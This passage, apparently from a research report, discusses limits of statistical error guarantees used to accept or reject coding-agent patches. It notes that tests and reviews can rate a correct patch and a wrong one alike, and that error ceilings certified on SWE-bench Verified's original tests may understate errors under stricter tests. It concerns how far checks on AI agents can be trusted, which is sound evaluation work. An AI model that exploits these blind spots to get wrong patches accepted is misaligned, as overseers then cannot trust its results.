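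The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the past ones, and that cases that look similar have similar chances of being right. For a coding agent, the two numbers from the debate could be replaced by, for example, the results of a bug-discriminating test and several reviews. The evidence on shared misreadings suggests that a right patch and a wrong one can look identical on these measures. A valid method would have to decline both, or accept both and count the wrong one against its ceiling.

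Some statistical limits apply to something other than wrong submissions. For example, Yang and colleagues' 2% limit covers only runs spoiled by early stopping, so it excludes patches that were wrong when the run stopped and would have stayed wrong if it had continued.

A ceiling on the error rate also covers only the errors that the calibration labels catch. If the labels come from hidden tests, the ceiling limits only the share of submissions that fail those tests. A rule certified at a 5% ceiling with SWE-bench Verified's original tests could therefore have a much higher error rate under Yu and colleagues' stricter tests.
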